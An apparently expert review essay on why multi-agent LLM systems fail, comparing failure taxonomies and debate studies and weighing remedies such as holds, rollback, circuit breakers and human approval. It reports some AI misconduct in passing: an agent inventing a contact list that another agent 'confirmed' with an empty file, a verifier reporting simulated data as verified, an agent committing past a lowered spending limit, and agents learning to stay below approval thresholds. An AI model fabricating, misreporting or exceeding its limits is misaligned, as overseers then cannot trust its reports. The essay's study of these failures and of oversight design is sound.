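Labeling failures takes more judgment than the percentages suggest. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to build a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester could read this request in a shared pool of messages but added tests for an unrelated function, and the reviewer then accepted them as correct. We could blame the tester for ignoring the request, the reviewer for approving the wrong tests, or the way the two worked together.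 Across thousands of traces, such choices largely determine the share of failures attributed to interaction.

### The inter-agent group in MAST

Several later studies take their labels from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. They developed it after closely analyzing 150 traces, then used a language model to apply it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. The percentages are shares of all the labels, and one trace can have several labels.

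| Group | Failure modes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) | 44% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32% |
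| Task verification | Verifying wrongly (9.1%), verifying too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 24% |

The second group accounts for about a third of failures, but not all of these require interaction between agents. MAST defines the group's largest mode, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, within a single agent. Without that mode, the group accounts for 19 per cent of failures. Another mode, drifting off task, can also occur in an agent working alone. The two modes that plainly require a second agent, ignoring its input and withholding information from it, account for less than 3 per cent.

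The share could also be higher than a third. A check may be missing because one agent omitted it or because each agent left it to another. Counting every verification failure as an interaction failure would bring the total to 56 per cent. The same labels are therefore consistent with almost any figure from 3 to 56 per cent.

Cemri and colleagues report good agreement between annotators. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 among human experts and 0.77 between the language model and the experts. These scores show that different people can apply the definitions consistently, but not that the modes in a group share a cause. Annotators could agree perfectly that an agent had contradicted its own reasoning, and that failure would still be grouped under "inter-agent misalignment".

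Agreement falls when annotators have to pick a main cause. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software experience classified failures using categories derived from MAST, and their agreement on the primary category was 0.62. All three chose the same step as the place to intervene in 74 per cent of cases. Some failures also fit MAST badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a group's forecasts drifted to a midpoint as the agents sought consensus, and finds no single MAST mode that matches this failure. The closest was mode 2.4, which the paper defines as agents interpreting the same target differently. Liu and colleagues use 2.4 for withheld information, so studies that cite the same taxonomy may not be counting the same thing.

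The share also depends on how much the agents communicate. As *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) points out, several modes in the inter-agent group can occur only if agents communicate. In software-repair runs where an outside rule decided when the agent would consult another model, many of the failures involved ignored advice. An agent that never receives advice can't ignore it, though it may fail just as often for other reasons.

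### Debates that end in the wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that interaction is to blame, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 debates on programming problems and on questions about medicine, finance, ethics and other subjects. Most involved three, five or seven agents. In a typical debate, each agent first answered alone, then read the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds. Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, Pitre and colleagues analysed the 3,211 that had lasted more than one round.

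They found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9 per cent of these debates and failures of consensus or decision in 83.4 per cent. The figures overlap because a debate can have several labels. Three annotators also labelled 200 of the failed debates. The broad categories that two annotators assigned to a debate overlapped by 82 per cent on average, and the finer labels by 73 per cent.

The figure for recovery is not very surprising, because the label comes close to restating the outcome. If an agent makes a mistake in the first round and the group still ends with the wrong answer, the group has by definition failed to recover, so the label will apply to nearly every failure.

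Pitre and colleagues therefore also examined 500 debates that ended correctly, and found at least one error in 91 per cent of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35 per cent, but recovery failures appeared in 37 per cent of the successful debates and 94 per cent of the failed ones. They conclude that successful groups also make mistakes but recover from them. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the model that labelled the successful debates was not told how each had ended, whereas the instructions for labelling the failed ones assumed that something had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret only the large differences.

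Another of their results avoids labels altogether. They compared the answer that most agents gave in the first round with the group's final answer.

| Majority after round one | Final answer | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |

In 92 per cent of the debates that ended with a wrong answer, most agents had been wrong before they read one another's answers. In the other 8 per cent, most agents had been right before the discussion. Across all the debates, groups went from a wrong majority to a right answer almost six times as often as the reverse. If the groups had voted after the first round, about 39 per cent of their answers would have been right, compared with 56 per cent after the debate.

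In 13.5 per cent of all debates, or about 30 per cent of those that ended wrongly, a minority started with the right answer but failed to change the outcome. A better discussion might have reached the right answer in these cases, but a simple vote would not have. Interaction is therefore to blame for a large share of the failures if we compare the group with an ideal discussion, but a small share if we compare it with a simple vote.

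The most effective remedy also had little to do with how the agents were organised. On two sets of questions that need facts from several documents, giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Failures labelled "premature consensus" became less common too. The agents had apparently agreed too early because they lacked information, so the label described how the debate ended more than why it ended that way. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly change the failure rate.

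### Rules that fix the answer

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Pitre and colleagues. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems that answer research questions or repair software. For every failure, annotators had to name one responsible component and one decisive step. They attributed roughly half the failures to components that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on the outside world, and 18 to 29 per cent to those that plan and coordinate.

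The annotators could not have reported that no component was responsible, because the definition excludes that answer. The decisive step is the earliest one after which failure was inevitable, and the component that acted at that step counts as responsible. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check it, the checker is responsible, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. This rule is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it classifies an interaction between two agents as one agent's failure. Also, 44 of the 220 failures come from a system with only one agent, where the "components" are its planning and tool-using functions.

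The three annotators first worked separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.72 on which component caused the failure and 0.64 on which step. They then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed. The published labels therefore name a single component for each failure, even where the annotators had first chosen different ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that many failures come from the design of the whole system, which makes them hard to blame on a single step. One of their methods tests a suspected step by rerunning it with a correction, but it checks only the next three steps, partly because the correction might not save the whole run.

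The file-transfer example would probably receive a different label under each of these schemes.

| Scheme | Likely label |
|---|---|
| MAST | Ignored input from another agent, and wrong verification |
| Pitre and colleagues | A correction that the group failed to take up |
| Chen and colleagues | The reviewer, who should have caught the tester's mistake |

A classification scheme can also guarantee the opposite result. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, each with private documents and permissions. Their 20 failure modes deliberately cover only failures that come from this separation, not general faults of the models. In one run, an agent preparing a legal document reported that an expert's report had "not been provided", although another agent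 had it and nobody had asked for it. They also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. These findings are useful for understanding how interaction fails, but they don't measure what share of all failures it causes, because the count excludes other kinds of failure.

The contents of the trace matter as much as the scheme. When Chen and colleagues hid the instructions and messages each agent had received, their best method for analysing an existing trace fell from 30 to 19 per cent accuracy in finding the decisive step. Without those messages, an agent misled by a bad one can look as if it made the mistake unprompted. Using several automatic judges doesn't remove the uncertainty. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models given the same material and definitions may still disagree about the cause.

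*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to Leveson's component interaction accident. A family of five wants a trip that costs no more than $3,000. Agents find lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each record is valid, so checking them separately would find no fault, but the total is $600 over budget. Anyone who has to blame one agent will name the one that combined the two records into an itinerary.

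### Whether topology changes the type of failure

If connections between agents contribute to failures, systems with different connections should fail in different ways. Liu and colleagues tested this on 851 traces from the MAST collection. They sorted the traces by type of system: layered, where work passes forward from stage to stage; centralised, with a coordinating agent; and those with a shared message pool.

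Each type tended to fail differently. In layered systems, agents withheld or ignored information more than expected, so facts from early stages never reached later ones. Centralised systems had more verification failures. Agents with a shared pool tended to contradict earlier work or their own reasoning, which Liu and colleagues attribute to later readers reinterpreting old messages. This resembles Perrow's tanker, where parts with no common function affected each other because they were close together.

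The differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 409.9, p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰). The p-value somewhat overstates the certainty, because the test treats labels as independent even though one trace can contribute several. It also doesn't measure how much the patterns differ.

A greater difficulty is that each trace's topology came from the framework that produced it, and frameworks also differ in their prompts and tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore built every topology in one framework and produced 102 traces with each. They report the same associations, but describe the match only as qualitative. Their finding that agents working as equals tend to wait for one another or confuse their roles has weaker support, because the MAST traces include no such systems and many of the extra traces came from runs in which the researchers had planted faults.

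The study also shows that a model's labels can depend on what it is told to expect. Liu and colleagues told a small language model each system's topology and how often each failure had occurred with that topology in earlier data. Its score for matching the MAST labels, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.17 to 0.35. A stronger model improved only from 0.37 to 0.40. The added information may have helped the small model read the traces, or the model may simply have favored labels it knew were common. Even the best score is low, so different automatic judges could produce quite different shares for each type of failure from the same traces.

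### Interaction failures in cloud services

Engineers have studied similar failures for longer in cloud services, whose programs have clearer specifications than agents do. In *Fail through the Cracks* (2023), Tang, Bhandari and colleagues examined cross-system interaction failures, in which two systems each behave correctly on their own terms but handle something they share in incompatible ways. They attributed 11 of 55 publicly reported cloud incidents, or 20 per cent, to such failures. They also analysed 120 cases from seven widely used open-source systems, but they selected only interaction failures, so these cases cannot show how common such failures are.

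One case involved Flink, which processes streams of data, and YARN, which allocates computing resources. Flink was written as if YARN would supply resources almost immediately. When YARN took longer, Flink repeated its requests so often that they overloaded YARN. The purchasing agent that reordered air filters made much the same mistake.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes another kind, the metastable failure, in which a trigger overloads a system and the overload sustains itself after the trigger is gone.

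Suppose a server can answer 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. Suppose also that if more than 100 arrive in one second, they all time out, and each user's program retries once in the next second. Then, for one second, 40 extra requests arrive.

| Second | New requests | Retries | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 80 | All answered |
| 2 | 120 | 0 | 120 | All time out |
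| 3 | 80 | 120 | 200 | All time out |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 160 | All time out |
| 5 and after | 80 | 80 | 160 | All time out |

The surge is over by the third second, but the server never recovers. It still receives 80 new requests a second, all of which it could answer before the surge, and now it answers none. Real servers usually fail less completely, but the feedback is the same. Nothing is broken, because the server works at its normal speed and each program retries as its designers intended.

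Whether this happens depends on how much spare capacity the server has. Suppose it had normally received 45 requests a second and a larger surge had brought it to the same peak of 120. In the fourth second it would have received 45 new requests and 45 retries, 90 in all, and could have answered every one. In this example, any normal load above 50 leaves the system open to a permanent overload. A service can therefore run for months at 80 per cent of its capacity and look efficient, then be permanently overloaded by a surge lasting one second.

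In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues attributed at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over about a decade to metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in their wider collection. The AWS outage of October 2025 had a similar phase, when server leases expired faster than the recovering system could renew them.

These shares of 20 and 27 per cent are not directly comparable with those for agents, and we cannot add them together because one outage might belong to both groups. They come from small samples of incidents serious enough for companies to report publicly. But the categories are more informative than most labels for agent failures because they separate what started a failure from what kept it going. Studies of debates could similarly record whether a wrong answer came from the first round or from later discussion.

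### What failed tasks cannot show

Most of the agent traces record failed tasks rather than accidents, which by Perrow's definition require damage to the system and by Leveson's require a loss. A debate that ends with the wrong answer to an exam question harms nobody, and a software repair that fails its tests may never reach a customer. The traces show how agents go wrong, but not which mistakes would cause serious harm or how often someone would catch them first.

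Collections of failed tasks also miss harm in tasks that succeed. For example, an agent can deliver a correct document while leaking confidential information to another company. For this reason, Shekkizhar and colleagues scored the finished work separately from each agent's conduct.

The share of failures caused by interaction also doesn't show whether such failures are becoming more common. Suppose that 1,000 runs produce 60 failures of single components and 40 from interaction. If a better model halves the component failures to 30 but leaves the interaction failures unchanged, interaction's share rises from 40 to 57 per cent. If the model instead cuts component failures to 15 and interaction failures to 20, the share is again 57 per cent, even though interaction failures have halved. Only the number of failures per run distinguishes the two cases.

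## Ways to loosen coupling and what each one costs

Perrow's remedy for a complex, tightly coupled system was to redesign it, as the designers of air traffic control did by spacing aircraft further apart. Rebuilding a reactor takes years, but the operator of an agent system can often add slack by changing a setting. That slack later causes delays, extra work and new ways for agents to interfere with one another.

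The remedies differ because coupling takes several forms. Leveson and colleagues list time, control and data coupling among the kinds engineers distinguish. In an agent system, time coupling means that one agent must act soon after another, control coupling means that one agent or program decides what another does, and data coupling means that agents read or change the same information. Agents can also fail together because of a shared cause, such as a common base model. Perrow would count shared data and shared causes as complexity, so some of these remedies reduce both coupling and what he calls complexity.

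| Means | What it loosens | Main cost | New interaction it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding actions before they take effect | Time | Every good action waits | Agents act on stale data, or wait for each other for ever |
| Queues and rate limits | Time | Less work gets done at busy times | Blocked agents retry and lengthen the queue |
| Checkpoints and rollback | Time | Storage, and an undo step for each outside action | A restored agent repeats a payment |
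| Automatic cut-offs | Control | False alarms stop good work | A sudden stop leaves tasks half finished |
| Human approval | Control and time | Staff time and delay | A tired approver passes everything |
| Separate permissions and data | Data and control | Agents lack information they need | Separate copies drift apart |
| Alternative information routes | Data | More links to maintain | Two sources conflict, or repeat one error |
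| Different base models | Shared cause | More testing and more suppliers | Models read the same message differently |

### Holds, queues and limits

A hold is a wait between an agent's decision and its effect. Reid and colleagues recommend such delays for markets where many agents might react to the same price cut at once, and cooling-off periods before purchases become final. The wait gives people time to cancel, but the situation can change in the meantime. In one of their invented cases, a buyer's agent with permission to spend $20,000 negotiates for several days. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to pay more than the new limit. The slow Enactor in the AWS outage similarly acted on an outdated check. An agent therefore has to check again when it commits.

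Agents that wait for each other can also get stuck. Suppose a flight agent won't pay for a seat until the hotel is confirmed, and a hotel agent won't pay for a room until the flight is. Both follow their rules and neither ever finishes, which programmers call a deadlock. A time limit ends the wait, but the agents may deadlock again if both restart.

A rate limit caps how many actions agents can take in a given period, and a queue holds the rest. A limit shared by several agents couples them. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that shares a fixed daily allowance for using an outside service. Each agent uses as much as its task requires, the allowance runs out early, and even agents that used little have to stop. Separate allowances prevent this, but then a busy agent may have to wait while another's allowance goes unused.

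### Rollback

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires an opposite action, such as a refund for a payment, to reverse each action taken outside the system since the last checkpoint, but some actions have no opposite. Checkpoints also use resources, and when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may require changes to the others'. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) mentions a system whose parallel bookings conflicted after a flight cancellation because it had no rollback and did not check the overall state.

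Restarting from a checkpoint can cause harm too. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none guarantees a tool action will run exactly once. Suppose an agent makes a bank transfer and the software then restores it to the moment before the transfer. When the agent repeats the request, the language model may write a new reference number, and the bank then accepts the request as a separate transfer. A conventional program can avoid this by sending the original number again.

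Programmers can write their own code to reverse side effects, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) calls such code complex and error-prone. It describes a tool that instead uses a language model to find the right reversal for each action, so a mistake by the model can make the recovery itself go wrong. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), rollback is the rarest capability in the long-running systems it covers, and the ability to undo outside effects is rarer still. Most of these systems could not identify which later decisions relied on a bad record. Many agent systems are therefore more tightly coupled than the ease of copying software suggests.

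### Cut-offs and approvers

An automatic cut-off, or circuit breaker, slows or stops agents when some measurement passes a threshold. Reid and colleagues suggest several tiers, from slower processing to a pause of the whole system. When agents from different organisations share a resource, they suggest keeping the thresholds secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them, but then the organisations cannot predict a stop or plan for one. When an agent is stopped, the stop must also reach any helper agents it has started, or the helpers will carry on without supervision.

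Human approval can make a system safer because a person can recognise a problem that nobody wrote a threshold for, but it requires enough reviewers to keep up with the agents. If agents propose ten actions a minute and a careful review takes two minutes, the company needs 20 reviewers working without a break. With fewer reviewers, people start to trust the agents' output too readily or approve requests by reflex. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, making the agents wait when requests exceed it, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

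They also suggest sending people only the risky or irreversible actions. If these make up 5 per cent of all actions, one reviewer is enough. However, a harmful interaction may consist of many actions that each look harmless, like the $9,999 purchases that stayed below a $10,000 approval threshold. A reviewer needs to see totals and sequences as well as single requests, and to have the authority to stop the agents.

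### Separate data, second sources and mixed models

Giving each agent only the records and permissions its task requires limits how far a mistake can spread. In a stricter version, agents work with placeholders such as a customer number, and a trusted program fills in the real details after checking who may receive them. Every agent then depends on that program. Restricting what agents share also conflicts with the reason for connecting them. Reid and colleagues give the example of a customer service department with separate agents for sorting requests, solving technical problems and handling escalated complaints. Those agents have to share what the customer has already said, and if each keeps its own copy, the copies may soon differ.

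A second source of information helps only if it has a separate origin. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. According to Reid and colleagues, other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, although the file itself resulted from o3's invention. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

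The group already included models from two companies, so mixing models did not stop the error from spreading. Different models make some different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time.

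### How long to hold an action

Suppose that agents commit r actions a minute and that staff notice a bad interaction d minutes after it begins. The software holds each action for h minutes, and staff can cancel it during that time. The number of bad actions that escape is

r × max(0, d − h)

The table uses r = 10 and d = 6.

| Length of hold | Bad actions that escape | Wait for each good action | Wait in a chain of four stages, each with a hold |
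|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | None | None |
| 4 minutes | 20 | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 0 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |

The last column shows that the position of a hold matters as much as its length. If the first three stages only produce drafts, the company can run them without holds and hold only the final action, just before it leaves the system. This protects customers and suppliers just as well, and the whole job waits six minutes instead of 24. A bad draft may still mislead the later agents, but nobody outside will have acted on it.

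### Problems that nobody notices

The calculation assumes that staff always notice after six minutes. Suppose instead that they notice nine out of ten bad interactions after six minutes and the tenth only after ten hours. Without a hold, an average of 654 actions per interaction take effect before staff notice (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 6,000). A six-minute hold reduces the average to 594. It stops all the harm in the cases noticed after six minutes but leaves about 91 per cent of the total. If staff noticed the tenth case after one hour, the average would be 114 without a hold.

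A hold may also delay discovery of the problem. In the factory where one agent kept reordering air filters, the company learned of the problem when the first delivery arrived on day 60. A five-day hold on orders would have moved that delivery to day 65, and by then the same five orders would have gone to the supplier. When people notice a problem only through its effects, d grows by as much as h and the hold achieves nothing. The hold would have worked if somebody had reviewed the held orders on day 14 and asked why there was a second one.

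Agents often fail to act on such evidence even when they have it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent systems. In 72 per cent, the log contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent or tool raised a warning in 31 per cent of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have repeated it.

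The 88 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often agents ignore evidence, because a collection of failures leaves out runs in which an agent used the evidence and recovered. A language model also did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues compared it with human labels only on where each error began. In 59 per cent of 88 runs, the model's choice was within one step of the step that people had marked as decisive. They report no such comparison for the labels about ignored evidence, and they did not base their judgments about what would have helped on experiments. Even so, the runs show that the extra time looser coupling provides is of little use when complexity hides the problem, unless somebody checks the work during that time.

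### The price of slack

Tight coupling often makes a system worth running. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do their job acceptably. A company that connects its agents to answer customers in seconds gains little if each answer waits an hour for approval.

The hold calculation helps to show when the price is worth paying. Suppose that a bad interaction begins f times a minute on average, that each escaped action costs L, and that delaying one action by a minute costs c. A hold no longer than d saves r × h × L per interaction and costs r × h × c every minute. It therefore pays for itself if

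f × L > c

The rate of actions and the length of the hold cancel out of the formula. If a bad interaction begins once in 30 days and each escaped action costs $500, a hold is worthwhile only if delaying an action costs less than about 1.2 cents a minute. Many payments to suppliers would meet that condition, but a bid in an online advertising auction would not, because such auctions close within milliseconds. Companies should therefore decide separately for each type of action whether to hold it, instead of slowing the whole system. The formula assumes that each minute of delay costs the same and that staff notice every problem, so it overstates the case for holds when problems stay hidden.

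Competition can remove slack even when everyone would be better off keeping it. A seller whose agents wait before changing a price may lose customers to one whose agents change prices immediately. Organisations without direct competitors face similar pressure. Leveson and colleagues recount that before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, while managers told staff that safety came first.

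Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail when agents from different organisations draw on a shared resource, because those that hold back lose out to those that don't. They want the shared platform to enforce common rules. A marketplace's single owner could do this, but nobody has the authority to impose a delay on every agent on the open internet.

Perrow's warning that safeguards add complexity applies here too. An operator who adopted all eight measures would have 28 pairs of safeguards that might interact. For example, a cut-off could stop an agent halfway through a rollback, or a hold could delay an action until its approval expires. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, argues instead that the remedy is often more multi-agent structure. It cites an experiment in which structured peer review among agents reduced ethical violations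 by 89 per cent. That is a large benefit, but the figure covers only one type of harm and does not measure any new failures the reviewers caused. In the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers often approved whatever passed the existing tests.

### Removing interactions instead

Some changes remove interactions without adding anything to the system. Leveson and colleagues prefer such changes to redundancy and protection systems, which they rank among the least effective and most costly ways to make a design safe. In the filter factory, the company could tell the records agent not to archive an order until the goods arrive. This would end the repeated orders without a hold, a monitor or an approver.

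Cutting a link can have the same effect. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked large populations of agents to recommend unfamiliar songs. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, and their choices produced runaway cascades, in which the songs' own appeal had less and less effect on which were recommended most. The agents were generally far more prone to herding than people, and less able to correct it. Hiding the counts removes this feedback because the agents then can't follow one another. But links also carry useful information. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, groups gave more right answers after discussion than a vote on their first answers would have.

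Restricting messages to a fixed format keeps the link between agents but reduces what can go wrong on it. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a plain sentence. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the boxes for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent asks for the missing details. But a form takes work to design and has no place for information its designer did not expect. Two agents may also interpret a box marked "deadline" differently.

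Using fewer agents removes whole sets of links. Reid and colleagues advise companies to consider whether a fixed workflow, in which ordinary software calls a language model at set points, could do the job. A single agent also avoids coordination, which used up much of the groups' reasoning budget in Kim and colleagues' experiments. However, merging two agents does not always remove the conflict between their instructions. One agent that ordered filters and archived old orders might still follow both rules and reorder every two weeks. It would also need both agents' permissions, so a single mistake could do more damage.

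| | Loosening coupling | Reducing complexity |
|---|---|---|
| How it prevents harm | People have time to stop a bad interaction | The bad interaction cannot occur |
| Whether somebody must notice the problem | Yes | No |
| What it costs | Delay or extra work on every run | Redesign, and the loss of some abilities |
| Where it fails | The problem stays hidden, or the action cannot wait | The task needs the link |

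If a company can choose, it makes sense to simplify first, because a system with fewer interactions is easier to watch and needs fewer holds. But simplification can remove the reason for using agents at all. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations usually get an agent system through a traditional risk assessment by restricting what it can do, which leaves mainly narrow, procedural tasks. An agent that must respond to unforeseen situations will keep some interactions that nobody can remove beforehand. For those, a company can still hold actions it cannot undo until someone has checked them against a source the agents do not control, such as the supplier's own list of orders.

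## Tests of looser coupling in agent systems and markets

A source that the agents do not control gives a company a second route to the facts, and alternative routes are one of Perrow's signs of loose coupling. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a route helps. They ran small teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including looking things up on simulated shopping and discussion sites, repairing software and doing office work. In most of the runs, they removed, delayed or altered a message between two agents.

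Each team had one of three topologies. In the sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat topology keeps this chain and adds a direct link from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor instructs the worker, then checks the evidence and decides. Each topology ran on three models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models.

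When a message went wrong, flat teams completed 53.0 per cent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for sequential teams and 3.2 per cent for hierarchical teams.

### Where the extra link helped

Messages pass through four stages, and almost all the benefit came at the last one. The table shows how much more often flat teams succeeded than the other teams when a message never arrived.

| Stage | What the message carries | Advantage of the flat topology |
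|---|---|---|
| Task dispatch | The task, on its way to the first agent | Left out of the tests, because the team might never start |
| Action request | An instruction or a request to use a tool | At most 0.5 percentage points |
| Observation | The result from a tool or website | At most 0.7 points |
| Evidence handoff | The worker's results, on their way to be checked | About 66.5 points |

The worker has already produced the evidence by the time of the handoff, so the direct link can deliver it even if the message to the verifier is lost. If an earlier message is lost, the worker may have no evidence to send by either route.

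The overall figures therefore depend on where the researchers placed the faults. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main comparison affected the handoff. If the direct link didn't help against the sixth, it added about 60 points on average against the other five. If the faults had been spread evenly across the three tested stages, the flat teams' lead would have been about 20 points instead of about 50. The faults in the main comparison also affected only the route through the verifier, so the direct link always carried an intact copy.

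Some teams had a second kind of slack, which was time to repeat an observation. In tasks on a shop's administration site, sequential and hierarchical teams still succeeded in 35 to 76 per cent of matched runs after losing an observation, because the worker was still browsing and could look again. In 110 such runs with DeepSeek, 82 teams later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 teams that received none all failed. When the loss occurred at the handoff, after browsing had ended, the success rate of both topologies fell to zero. Teams working on software repair, office tasks or the discussion site could not look again, and none of their matched runs succeeded after losing a request or an observation.

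These results are evidence against equating dense links with tight coupling. The flat team had one more link than the sequential team and tolerated faults far better, because the extra link provided an alternative route. However, a difference of one link is little evidence about teams of fifty. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the groups with the most elaborate connections had the most coordination failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody has validated ways of matching topology to task in long programming projects, where files persist and simultaneous edits conflict.

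In a matched set of 1,408 cases, switching to the flat topology rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5 per cent. The two changes rescued almost entirely different runs. The small effect of switching models is unsurprising for lost messages, since no model can read a message it never received. It is more informative for altered messages, which a careful agent might have questioned, but none of the three models tested was a leading model in 2026.

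Each of these failures began with a part that the researchers had broken on purpose. The study therefore tests coupling, but not whether agents fail when every part works. It also doesn't estimate how often messages go wrong in ordinary use.

### The silent failures that remained

Lost handoffs caused no silent failures in the runs with complete records, because something visibly stopped. When messages arrived with parts missing, 76 per cent of the resulting failures were silent. In one run on the discussion site, three required pieces of evidence disappeared from a message that otherwise looked normal, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the supporting evidence was incomplete. Some failures in this study are therefore unsupported answers rather than wrong ones.

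The extra link removed many visible failures but hardly any silent ones, which nobody notices. Among runs with complete records, 94.6 per cent failed in the sequential topology and 32.1 per cent in the flat one. Silent failures fell only from 17.6 to 16.6 per cent of runs, so their share of all failures rose from less than a fifth to just over half. An operator who saw total failures drop by two-thirds might be falsely reassured.

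A second copy of the evidence helps little if no agent compares it with the first. In the software-repair tasks, every flat run with a partly missing message failed, even though the direct link had carried all the evidence. Altered messages caused only 3.1 per cent of flat runs to fail on the same tasks. On the shopping tasks, altered messages did more damage than partly missing ones, causing 99.6 per cent of flat runs to fail compared with 53.0 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attribute these differences to what each task needs from the message and how the final check evaluates it.

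### What extra protection could repair

In a further 1,098 runs, the researchers tried two kinds of protection. The first resends lost messages and blocks duplicates. The second checks whether evidence is complete and consistent, and looks it up again if it isn't. Of 106 runs that failed without protection, 72 succeeded only with the first kind and the other 34 only with the second.

In a related test, flat teams without protection completed every task, but in 97.2 per cent of the runs an agent accepted incorrect evidence. HRO researchers would treat these runs as near misses, which a count of completed tasks does not show. Checking the evidence eliminated the near misses.

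Protection stopped working when the same fault affected the repair. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18.

| Where the fault strikes | Sequential, without protection | Sequential, with protection | Flat, without protection | Flat, with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first handoff only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The handoff and later recovery messages | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

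The last row shows a common-cause failure. The results are all or nothing because the researchers chose exactly which routes to damage. The experiment cannot show how often one cause would damage every route in practice.

### Holds, queues and approval gates

Other experiments in 2026 tested stops, queues and approvals. By October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of the simplest measure, a hold of fixed length, on teams of agents.

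In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested holds that begin after an alert. Their system records what each agent has read, so it can trace where a faulty output went and hold only the actions that depend on it. They planted faults in seven-agent workflows and compared their system with the controls in two existing software packages, A2A and LangGraph.

| Response to the alert | Runs with no further faulty action | Healthy work kept without repeating it (median) |
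|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Return to a checkpoint (LangGraph) | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Pause everything the fault has reached (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Hold only selected actions (Airlock) | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually came too late, because other agents had already read its output. Rolling back to a checkpoint prevented further faulty actions but repeated 25 actions in the outside world, which is dangerous when the actions are payments.

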